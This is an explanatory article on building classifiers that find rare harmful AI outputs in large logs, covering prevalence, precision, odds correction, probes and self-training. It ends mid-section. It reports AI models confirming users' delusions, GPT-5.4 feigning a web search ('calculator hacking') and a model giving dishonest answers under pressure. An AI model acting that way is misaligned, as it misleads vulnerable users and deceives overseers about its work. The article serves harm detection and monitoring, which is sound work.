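# Training Classifiers for Rare Harmful AI Outputs from Few Expert Labels and Large Unlabelled Logs

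## What is the task, and why does rarity make it hard?

A harm classifier is a program that takes a transcript, the record of one exchange or session with an AI model, and scores how likely it is that the model produced a particular kind of harmful output. AI developers use these classifiers to search their logs of stored transcripts. Training one usually takes thousands of transcripts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, but few such examples exist for rare harms. A log may hold millions of transcripts, with the harm in perhaps one of every thousand. Semi-supervised learning methods address this problem by training a classifier on both the few transcripts that experts have labelled and the many that nobody has read.

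A large developer has far more logs than people can read. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the classifiers that monitor traffic to its AI model, Claude, must process trillions of tokens (word fragments) while limiting both computing costs and action against harmless content. A clinician who spent five minutes on each transcript would need about 83,000 hours, or some forty working years, to read a million of them. A developer can more realistically pay for a few hundred or a few thousand expert labels, and the classifier has to score everything else.

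Some harmful outputs take expertise to recognise, such as an assistant's confirmation of a user's delusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations with Claude for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave a user with false beliefs about the world. On their scale, a conversation is moderate if the assistant validates questionable beliefs, and severe if it confirms delusional ones or supplies fabricated information. Telling these apart requires reading the whole conversation and knowing something about what delusions look like. Even specialists disagree with each other: in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement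 limits how precisely a classifier can be tested against one clinician's labels.

### Harmful outputs and harmful requests

The expert labels what the model wrote, not what the user asked for. To compare the two, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They labelled the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs using another model, which they had checked against two human annotators. The source datasets marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. At least 93% of the responses to prompts marked malicious were safe. The prompt's label matched the response's label on 50.46% of pairs, about as often as a coin toss would.

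Part of this gap exists because two of the four datasets used "malicious" to mean an attempt to slip instructions past the model rather than a request for something dangerous. The prompts also came from public collections and the models were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. But a classifier that learned to spot malicious prompts would still have learned the wrong task, because the goal is to detect harmful outputs.

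Harm can also follow an innocent request. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of severe cases in which users reported being watched or persecuted and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". These users were asking for reassurance or an opinion. The study had already screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so a filter for bad requests would not have caught these cases.

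A single message is not always enough to determine the label. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, and that those signs may be in a separate conversation. A classifier therefore needs the whole transcript, and even then it will miss harm that is only visible across several conversations.

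### How rare is harm in real traffic?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Someone who sends two hundred messages in a week counts once among users and two hundred times among messages, and a single message with explicit indicators is enough to include that person in the first figure. Because the units and definitions both differ, we cannot convert one figure into the other.

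These rates also describe users' states. If a user writes about suicide and receives an excellent answer, the transcript is a negative example for a classifier of harmful outputs. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update, but it did not give their underlying rate in all traffic.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to what a transcript classifier needs, because they counted conversations and, for reality distortion, rated the assistant's side. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Their rates describe potential harm, because a single conversation seldom shows whether the user came to believe what the assistant confirmed.

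A third source, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, counts the model's own turns. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a mild deception, but clearly one by the model itself.

| Source | What the rate covers | Unit | Rate | Per million |
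|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | Weekly users | 0.07% | 700 |
| | | Messages | 0.01% | 100 |
| OpenAI | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| | | Messages | 0.03% | 300 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% | 760 |
| Anthropic, on the same study | Severe potential to distort the user's actions | Conversations | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |
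| Williams and colleagues | Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | Assistant turns | 35.2 per 100,000 | 352 |

All of these numbers depend on automated measurement, and rarity makes them sensitive to small errors. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. But in Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate reality distortion potential appears in about 1 in 245 conversations and severe in about 1 in 1,300, so if the classifier rated even a small share of the moderate cases one level too high, the severe rate would rise a good deal. A cheaper screening model had also dropped roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations before the main classifier ran.

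Other harms are much rarer than anything in the table. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found rates that spanned four orders of magnitude across the categories OpenAI tracks, which include help with biological weapons and violent extremism. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays past conversations with a new model, and says this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

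### One million transcripts

A made-up log of 1,000,000 transcripts shows how such rates affect a classifier. In this log, 1,000 transcripts are positives, meaning they contain the harmful output, and the other 999,000 are negatives. The prevalence, the true share of positives, is 0.1%, not far from the rate of severe reality distortion potential on Claude.ai.

The classifier scores every transcript and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose that at this threshold it flags 900 of the 1,000 positives. Its recall, the share of all positives that it flags, is then 90%. If its false-positive rate, the share of all negatives that it flags, is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives.

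| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negatives | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives: 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. An expert who works through the flagged pile will read eleven harmless transcripts for each harmful one. With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

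precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Precision depends on the prevalence π in the log as well as on the classifier's recall r and false-positive rate f. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision on a test set that is half positives. If those two rates stay the same, its precision would be 77% at the 3.66% prevalence of Mishra and colleagues' corpus, and below 1% at one positive in 10,000. A precision figure from a benchmark is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in the logs unless the two have similar prevalence.

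For half of the flags in the million-transcript log to be correct, with recall still at 90%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 negatives. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers recall. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its post on sensitive conversations and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

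A precision of 8% is rather good for choosing which outputs experts should read, since the flagged outputs include nine-tenths of the positives and are more than eighty times richer in them than the log. It would be indefensible as grounds for suspending accounts automatically.

Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when harmful transcripts are rare. A program that flags nothing labels 999,000 of the million transcripts correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than the 98.99% of the classifier in the table, even though its recall is zero. Agreement between human labellers is misleading in the same way when most items are negatives. Mishra and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 92.57% of 1,050 pairs, yet one of them marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance,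 was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Rarity also leaves the classifier with few positive examples to learn from. If experts label 1,000 transcripts at random from this log, they will find one positive on average, and there is a 37% chance that they find none. They would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To collect a hundred positives, they would need to read around 100,000 transcripts, which is too many for experts to label.

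Unlike in this example, a real developer does not know that the log contains 1,000 positives and has to estimate the prevalence. The developer also does not see the 100 positives that were missed. These are among 989,110 unflagged transcripts, about one in every 9,900, so measuring recall also requires searching for rare cases.

### What unlabelled transcripts can add

Supervised learning trains a classifier only on labelled examples. Unsupervised learning uses no labels; an algorithm might group transcripts by wording, for instance, without identifying which groups are harmful. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. Its most common form in this setting is self-training, in which the classifier labels transcripts for its next round of training.

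Unlabelled transcripts can help only if their distribution is informative about the labels. Semi-supervised methods usually assume that similar transcripts tend to share a label. Suppose experts have labelled forty transcripts in which an assistant confirms a delusion, nearly all of them about neighbours spying on the user. The unlabelled log also contains cases about secret messages in song lyrics, and some in which the user brings up both delusions. Because the mixed cases resemble both other groups, a semi-supervised method can extend the label from the spying cases to the mixed ones, and then to the song-lyric cases, which no expert has labelled.

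The labels depend on how the algorithm measures similarity. Two transcripts may share a topic, a tone and nearly all of the user's words, and differ only in whether the assistant confirmed the delusion or gently questioned it. An algorithm that measures similarity by topic will give both the same label. Mishra and colleagues' corpus suggests that such pairs are common. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven. The other 491 drew harmful responses from some models and safe responses from others.

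The assistant's text carries much of the missing information. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts paired with responses, then tested them with and without the response. They scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score roughly the prevalence, here 0.036. Four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the response added. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, went from 0.05 to 0.885. The comparison somewhat overstates the response's value, since none of the five had trained on prompts alone. They had also learned from nearly 30,000 labelled pairs, about a thousand of them harmful. A developer with a few hundred expert labels has far fewer examples from which a classifier can learn which differences between similar transcripts matter,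 and the unlabelled log does not mark those differences.

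## How should the first labelled set be built?

Random sampling requires too many expert labels when harms are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 50 positives takes about 50,000 labels, and rarer harms take even more. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. If harmful outputs were as rare as these prompts, finding 50 would take about 125,000 labels at the first rate and 294,000 at the second.

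A trained classifier could pick out transcripts that are likely to be harmful for the experts to label, but nobody can train one without positive examples. The OpenAI paper calls this the cold start problem. Developers search for the first positives by other means. Every search method finds some kinds of harm more easily than others, and the first classifier will be worse at detecting the kinds that the search missed.

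### Where to find the first positives

A keyword search, or a Boolean search that combines terms with AND, OR and NOT, needs no labels and can cover the whole log. Both miss harm expressed in words that nobody thought to include, and both return false matches. *Assessing the use of unstructured electronic health record data* describes a search for firearm terms in clinical notes that matched the name "Gunther" and the word "shot" where it meant an immunisation. Labelled as negatives, false matches can still teach a classifier that a keyword alone does not indicate harm.

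The bigger difficulty in searching for harmful outputs is that they may not contain distinctive words. A search for "watching me" will find users who believe they are under surveillance, whether or not the assistant's reply was harmful.

A language model can do better here, because a developer can describe the harm to it in a paragraph and have it screen transcripts by meaning. The harmful transcripts it misses are likely to be the subtle ones for which the developer wanted experts. Losses like those in Sharma and colleagues' study stay hidden unless someone checks a sample of the transcripts the model rejects.

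User reports come from real traffic and cost little, but they depend on the user noticing the harm and objecting to it. Users have little reason to complain when the assistant confirms their delusions or gives them dangerous instructions they asked for.

Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful outputs, can supply positives even for harms that almost never occur in the logs. Their transcripts will tend to look like attacks and under-represent harm that follows an innocent request. Synthetic examples, which a language model writes from a few real ones, may also be skewed because they can repeat that model's style. Combining several of these sources makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

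### Searching crisis-line conversations

In *Improving Text Classification with Boolean Retrieval for Rare Categories*, Chew, Weitzel and colleagues (2023) used keyword search to start building a classifier for a rare topic, firearm violence. Their data were about 2.5 million conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service.

They began with 23 keywords from subject experts, which matched 52,461 conversations. An algorithm that finds words used in similar contexts suggested 14 more terms, ranging from plurals to bullet calibres, but these added only 387 conversations. The team then read the conversations where a counsellor, asked in a survey how the texter planned to attempt suicide, had mentioned a firearm. Seven terms from this reading, including "gsw" (gunshot wound) and "shoot myself", added another 9,187 conversations. Developers searching logs for a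 harmful output should probably read some confirmed cases before they write the query.

Four coders labelled 1,200 of the matching conversations in three rounds. After each round, the team trained a classifier, examined the messages on which the classifier, the coders and the keywords disagreed, and revised the query. The final query had 123 terms and matched 69,770 conversations. The coders also labelled 400 conversations that matched no keyword, some flagged by the classifier and some not, so that the training data would include examples from the rest of the database. The final classifier flagged 71,839 conversations, or 2.8% of the total.

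On 320 labelled conversations kept out of training, the classifier had 100% precision and 95% recall, compared with 92% and 99% for the final keyword list. But 219 of the 320 were positives, so this precision does not apply to the whole database. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of negatives would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 101 negatives in the test. If the classifier had that false-positive rate and prevalence were near 3%, about half of its flags across the database would be wrong. The actual share may well be lower, because many of the test negatives contained firearm terms and were harder to classify than average.

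The team also checked recall without relying on their keywords. Counsellors had sent gun-violence resources to texters in 57 conversations. Of these, 54 concerned firearms, and the classifier flagged 49 of those 54 (91%). With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. Chew and colleagues point out that the resources came from groups focused on preventing gun violence, so the check is less informative about people who were considering shooting themselves.

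This is encouraging evidence for keyword search, but firearm violence is easier to find than most harmful outputs. It was nearly thirty times as common as a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%, it has a recognisable vocabulary, and coders judged explicit statements rather than implied meaning. Chew and colleagues warn that a first keyword list may be hard to write for a concept without distinctive words. They also had a ready supply of negatives, because they labelled single messages and most messages in a firearm conversation do not mention firearms. For whole documents, they advise adding examples from outside the keyword matches sooner, and this advice applies to transcripts.

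*Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) compares ways of using people's time on a related problem, keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. Chew and colleagues report that work by the same pair found it best for people to search for positives first, then label further examples chosen by a classifier. Whether those later labels can correct bias in the first set is a separate question.

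*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* simulated users who started with no labels. Adding text search to their sampling gave the classifier positives without making it generalise worse, but the resulting labels no longer gave an unbiased estimate of its performance. A developer who searches for training examples therefore needs a separate random sample for testing.

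### Equal numbers, and the correction they require

If the search has found 50 positives, a balanced initial subset adds about 50 negatives, however rare positives are in the logs. A classifier that labels everything negative would then be wrong on half the training examples, so it has to learn features that separate the classes. The subset also needs only about 100 expert labels.

Training on a balanced set makes the classifier score transcripts as if half of them were harmful. Some later rebalancing methods also use the class shares of the labelled set as the target for pseudo-labels, so a balanced set gives them the wrong target.

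Bayes' theorem provides a correction for the scores. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. For a transcript x, the theorem says that

odds of harm given x = [p(x | harm) / p(x | no harm)] × overall odds of harm.

The ratio in brackets measures how much more often transcripts like x occur among positives than among negatives. If positives in the training set resemble positives in the logs, and the same holds for negatives, this ratio is the same in both places and only the overall odds differ. Dividing the equation for the logs by the equation for the training set cancels the ratio and leaves

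corrected odds = predicted odds × (true odds of harm / odds of harm in the training set).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same rule for any number of classes. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the training odds are 1 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the true odds are 1 to 999. A score of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1, therefore becomes odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%.

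| Score after 50:50 training | Probability at prevalence 0.1% | Probability at prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) bases the correction on how over-represented the rare class is in the training data. If the ratio of rare to common examples is 1:2 in training and 1:6 in nature, the rare class is over-represented by a factor of 3. In the balanced subset here the factor is 999, so the correction divides the predicted odds of the rare class by 999.

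The correction doesn't change the order of the transcripts, so experts who read the thousand highest-scoring ones will read the same thousand either way. The correction matters when someone treats a score as a probability, for example by accepting everything above 0.95 as harmful.

A large correction also makes small errors in the original scores important. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves an error in the log odds unchanged, but can enlarge or shrink the error in probability. Suppose a classifier gives a transcript 0.99 when the right score on balanced data is 0.95. At a prevalence of 0.1%, these scores correct to 9% and 2%. A score of 0.999 would correct to 50%, and hardly any classifier trained on only 50 positives can reliably tell 0.99 from 0.999. The formula also needs the true prevalence, which the developer can usually only estimate,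 and an estimate of twice the true value doubles the corrected odds.

A more basic problem is that the correction assumes each class looks the same in the training set as in the logs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) says the correction works when a disease becomes more or less common but still presents in the same way. A single multiplier cannot correct for changes within a class, which a keyword search can introduce. Positives found by the search over-represent harms that contain the keywords, and negatives taken from its false matches are much more similar to the positives than ordinary transcripts are.

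*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) shows the formula failing for a related reason on data balanced with SMOTE, which creates synthetic positives between existing ones. The correction slightly raised expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.090 to 0.096, because the synthetic positives did not have the same distribution as real ones. Refitting the scores to labelled examples kept out of training reduced the error to 0.026. The experiment used ensembles of decision trees rather than language models, but the same reasoning applies to any synthetic positives. For rare harms, refitting requires many labels because the held-out examples must represent the logs and include enough positives.

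### Why more negatives can help

The formula can reverse the change that balancing makes to the overall odds, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce. But a developer who balances by discarding negatives also loses what the classifier could have learned from them.

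*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves that when positives are very rare, the error in a model's estimated parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of positives rather than the total number of examples. Discarding most negatives is therefore safe, provided that those kept still greatly outnumber the positives. Keeping only as many negatives as positives increases the variance of the estimates.

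A simpler calculation shows roughly how large this effect is. If two groups are equally spread out, the variance of the difference between their averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the sum is 0.040. With the same 50 positives, it falls to 0.021 at 1,000 negatives and only to 0.020 at 50,000. By this estimate, twenty negatives per positive give nearly all of the benefit.

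Wang and colleagues also found that the most informative negatives tend to be those that a preliminary model thinks likely to be positive. For a classifier of confirmed delusions, these might be transcripts in which a user describes being watched and the assistant responds well. Favouring such cases changes the mix of negatives, so each negative needs a correction based on its chance of selection. Wang and colleagues build this correction into training by adding the logarithm of one over that chance to the model's log odds. They tested the method on advertising click data with more than 0.3 trillion records. Their theorems describe what happens as the number of positives grows large, so they are only a rough guide for someone who has ten positives.

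### The evidence from activation probes

Experiments with very few positives suggest the same conclusion. In the workshop paper *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and many more negatives.

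In one task, the probe had to detect spam in the Enron-Spam email collection from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives in the imbalanced condition. In the other, which is closer to finding harmful outputs, the probe had to detect Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own dishonest responses on the MASK benchmark, with 340 negatives available. MASK's prompts pressure a model into contradicting an answer it gave correctly under neutral questioning. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the spam probes on SMS messages to see whether they would transfer.

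They measured AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the average change, across the five best probes, from using many negatives instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives.

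| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty benchmark | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives helped on both main tasks. With 50 to 150, the gain in AUC had nearly disappeared, although recall on the honesty benchmark still improved by about four percentage points. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall in both ranges. A probe trained on many negative emails may be learning what ordinary Enron mail looks like, which would be little use on other data. That would be a problem for a developer whose first labelled set came from one model or one group of users.

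The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate do not depend on prevalence, so the comparison between training methods is still valid. Precision in the logs would still be poor, as it was in the million-transcript example with the same false-positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the underlying model already classified correctly when asked directly. This suited their aim of testing whether a probe can read out information the model has, but it removed the hard cases. The model may not detect an expert-labelled harm at all.

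### Weighting the classes

The disagreement over balancing is smaller than it looks, because most of these probes gave some examples more weight than others. Training reduces a loss, which is the sum of the penalties for wrong predictions. A class-weighted loss multiplies each penalty by a weight that is larger for the rarer class. Tyagi and Heimersheim used such weights for two of their four types of probe. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive gets 175 times the weight of each negative, so each class has half of the total weight.

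The classifier can therefore no longer do well by calling everything negative, which is the main benefit of a balanced set, and it still learns from all 1,750 negatives. Its scores come out as if the classes were equal in size, so they need the same odds correction as scores from 50:50 training. The attention probes, which had no class weights in the listed settings, had lower AUC on imbalanced data and often reached high recall when trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. This fits the idea that weighting makes the extra negatives usable, although these probes also differed from the others in design.

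Weighting only partly reconciles the two approaches, because it adds no information about the positives. If an expert mislabels one of the ten positives, that mistake carries as much weight as 175 negatives. Mistakes among the negatives are far less serious, so a developer could treat a random sample of unread transcripts as negative and use the experts' time for likely positives and near misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 transcripts contains about two positives.

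### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding synthetic positives. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 1 to 10 real spam emails and had it write more, rejecting exact duplicates. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails did. Averaged over 13 probe designs, tripling was slightly better. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails.

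This is probably because the probes began to learn the generator's style. The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to each other. Probes that compared each email with the average positive example were affected most, since a batch of similar emails can pull that average away from real spam. Probes trained on sparse features, a representation in which only a few of many values are active at once, kept improving even at twenty times.

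Spam is easy to imitate, but a confirmed delusion may develop over forty turns. A generator could produce a conversation of that length that looks similar but lacks what makes the real case harmful. An expert would have to read the synthetic transcripts before they could be used as positives, which would offset some of the effort saved.

### When to stop balancing

Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, studied how the balance should change as a labelled set grows. Their classifiers labelled news articles as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards a named person or organisation. In the Slovenian collection, only 1.2% of test records were unfavourable. They revealed existing labels either in random order or in an order that favoured the rare classes, and trained a new classifier at each of ten labelled-set sizes. They scored each classifier by macro-F1,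 which combines precision and recall within each class and averages the results across classes.

Favouring the rare classes beat random order by 6.27 points with 1% of the labels and by 7.51 points with 5%. But random order was ahead by 5.24 points at 2%, and it was also ahead from 10% to 40%. Some of this is noise, because the scores of classifiers trained on the identical full set still varied by 3.32 points. The experiment also left out the cost of finding rare examples, because the labels already existed. The researchers estimate that screening for 1,000 rare examples at a prevalence of 1% would cost about €20,833, even at half a minute per candidate and €25 an hour. At 0.1%, it would cost ten times as much.

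Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that early balancing is a way to give every class enough initial examples, and that their results do not support keeping an equal ratio afterwards. In a related comparison, they added only neutral and favourable records. Performance on the unfavourable class could still improve, perhaps because the new records covered more people, organisations and contexts.

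## How does self-training use unlabelled transcripts, and what has it gained?

A classifier trained on the first labelled set is usually weak, but some of its predictions will be right. Self-training takes the classifier's most confident predictions on unlabelled transcripts, treats them as labels, and trains a new classifier on these and the expert labels. Suppose the assistant writes "CONFIRMED" in most of the expert-labelled positives. The first classifier will give high scores to other transcripts with that word, and some of these may also contain "your instincts are right". The next classifier can learn the second phrase from them and then find transcripts without "CONFIRMED", but it can also learn the first classifier's mistakes.

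### The loop

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard procedure. Applied to transcripts, it has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the expert labels.
2. Use it to score every unlabelled transcript.
3. Turn the confident predictions into pseudo-labels: "harmful" for scores above an upper threshold, "harmless" for scores below a lower one. Leave the other transcripts unlabelled.
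4. Train a new classifier on the expert labels and the pseudo-labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the transcripts that are still unlabelled.
6. Stop when none are left, or when no remaining prediction is confident enough.

Step 3 has to be selective. If the classifier labelled the whole log at once, the next classifier would learn to reproduce those labels, mistakes included, and would perform about as well as the first.

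In step 4, training minimises

average loss on expert labels + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + a penalty on complexity,

where γ controls how much the pseudo-labels count. The formula averages each group separately. With γ = 1, 200 expert labels therefore have the same total influence as 10,000 pseudo-labels, and each expert label counts fifty times as much as a pseudo-label. A developer who simply pooled the two groups would give the pseudo-labels fifty times the influence of the experts.

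In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) trace self-training to work by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975, and credit Lee (2013) with the version that neural networks now commonly use. A related method, co-training, uses two classifiers that see different parts of each example and label data for each other. An early application classified web pages, with one classifier reading the words on the page and the other the links pointing to it. Co-training is probably a poor fit for transcripts split into prompts and responses, because it assumes that each part alone is enough to determine the label. Most malicious prompts in Mishra and colleagues' corpus received safe responses, which suggests that the prompt alone is not enough.

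### Choices within the loop

A pseudo-label can be hard or soft. A hard label records only the more likely class, so a transcript with a score of 0.96 becomes "harmful". A soft label keeps the 0.96, and the next classifier learns to reproduce that uncertainty. Sharpening a soft label moves it part of the way towards 0 or 1. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between sharpened and hard labels after discarding low-confidence predictions, so they chose hard labels, which need one fewer setting.

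A higher threshold produces fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. In the same image experiments, a threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error. Raising it to 0.97 or 0.99 increased the error only slightly, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. Other methods take a fixed share of the most confident predictions and increase that share each round. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on the classifier's confidence, which may be biased when there are few labels.

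For rare harms, a score threshold of 0.95 can admit transcripts whose probability of harm is far below 95%. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of only about 2% after correcting for a prevalence of 0.1%. A corrected probability of 95% would require an original score of about 0.99995, which is too fine a distinction for a classifier trained on a few hundred examples. Negatives are easier to identify confidently, since a score of 0.05 corrects to a probability of harm of about 0.005%.

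The developer must also decide whether to retrain the classifier from scratch each round or continue training the existing one. Continuing takes less compute, but the classifier may retain what it learned from an early wrong pseudo-label even after that label is gone. Retraining from scratch avoids this only if the developer also recomputes the old pseudo-labels. Amini and colleagues' loop never recomputes them, because a transcript leaves the unlabelled pool once it has a pseudo-label. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) describes a compromise for pseudo-labels from a language model. Two reinitialised classifiers train first on the pseudo-labels and then on the original labelled examples, so the more reliable labels come last.

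Running the loop until it has used up the log may be wasteful. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021) started with 5,000 labelled images in ten categories and added 10,000 pseudo-labelled images in each of three rounds (*Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*). The table shows the accuracy of three neural networks, each trained on its own pseudo-labels.

| Network | Labels only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
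|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 72.5% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.2% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 70.4% |

Two of the networks made most of their gains in the first round, and one got slightly worse in the third. In another setup, the same networks trained on pseudo-labels from their averaged predictions, each using a different random sample of the data. After three rounds, they were 2.4 to 5.4 points more accurate than when each trained on its own pseudo-labels.

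A developer can see when improvement stops by testing the classifier after each round on labelled transcripts kept out of training, although such a set is expensive to build when the harm is rare.

### FixMatch

FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues introduced, trains on small batches of labelled and unlabelled examples and computes new pseudo-labels for each batch instead of working in separate rounds. It makes a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled example. The classifier's prediction on the lightly altered copy becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes its prediction on the heavily altered copy towards that label.

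The total loss is ℓₛ + λℓᵤ, where ℓₛ is the ordinary loss on labelled examples and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled ones. For a batch of N unlabelled examples u,

ℓᵤ = (1/N) Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ τ] × H(q̂(u), p(u′)).

Here q(u) is the classifier's class probabilities for the lightly altered copy, and q̂(u) is the most likely class. The classifier's prediction on the heavily altered copy, u′, is p(u′). The bracketed term is 1 if the highest probability in q(u) reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class.

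Suppose the threshold τ is 0.95 and the classifier gives the lightly altered copy of a transcript a 0.97 probability of being harmful, so the pseudo-label is "harmful". If the heavily altered copy scores only 0.60, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and training raises that score. If the lightly altered copy had scored 0.90, the transcript would have added nothing to the loss. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabelled data have little influence at first and more as the classifier becomes more confident.

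The heavy alteration stops the classifier from relying on one feature. If a paraphrase removes "CONFIRMED" but the pseudo-label is still "harmful", the classifier has to find other evidence of harm in the text. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% with 250 labels, compared with 49.78% for pseudo-labelling without heavy alteration. When Sohn and colleagues used light alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above chance.

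A photograph's label usually stays correct when the image is flipped, shifted or distorted. But a transcript may be labelled harmless because of one sentence in which the assistant questions a delusion. If a paraphrase drops that sentence, the transcript becomes harmful, and FixMatch would still train the classifier to label it harmless.

The choice of labelled examples also matters a great deal when there are very few. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch's median accuracy was 78% when the images were the most typical of their classes and 10% when they were outliers. Sohn and colleagues ranked the images using models trained on the full labelled collection, so a developer with few labels could not select typical examples this way. Still, the result is a reason to worry about positives from red-teamers or a narrow keyword search, which may be untypical of the harm in the logs.

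### Stability and agreement

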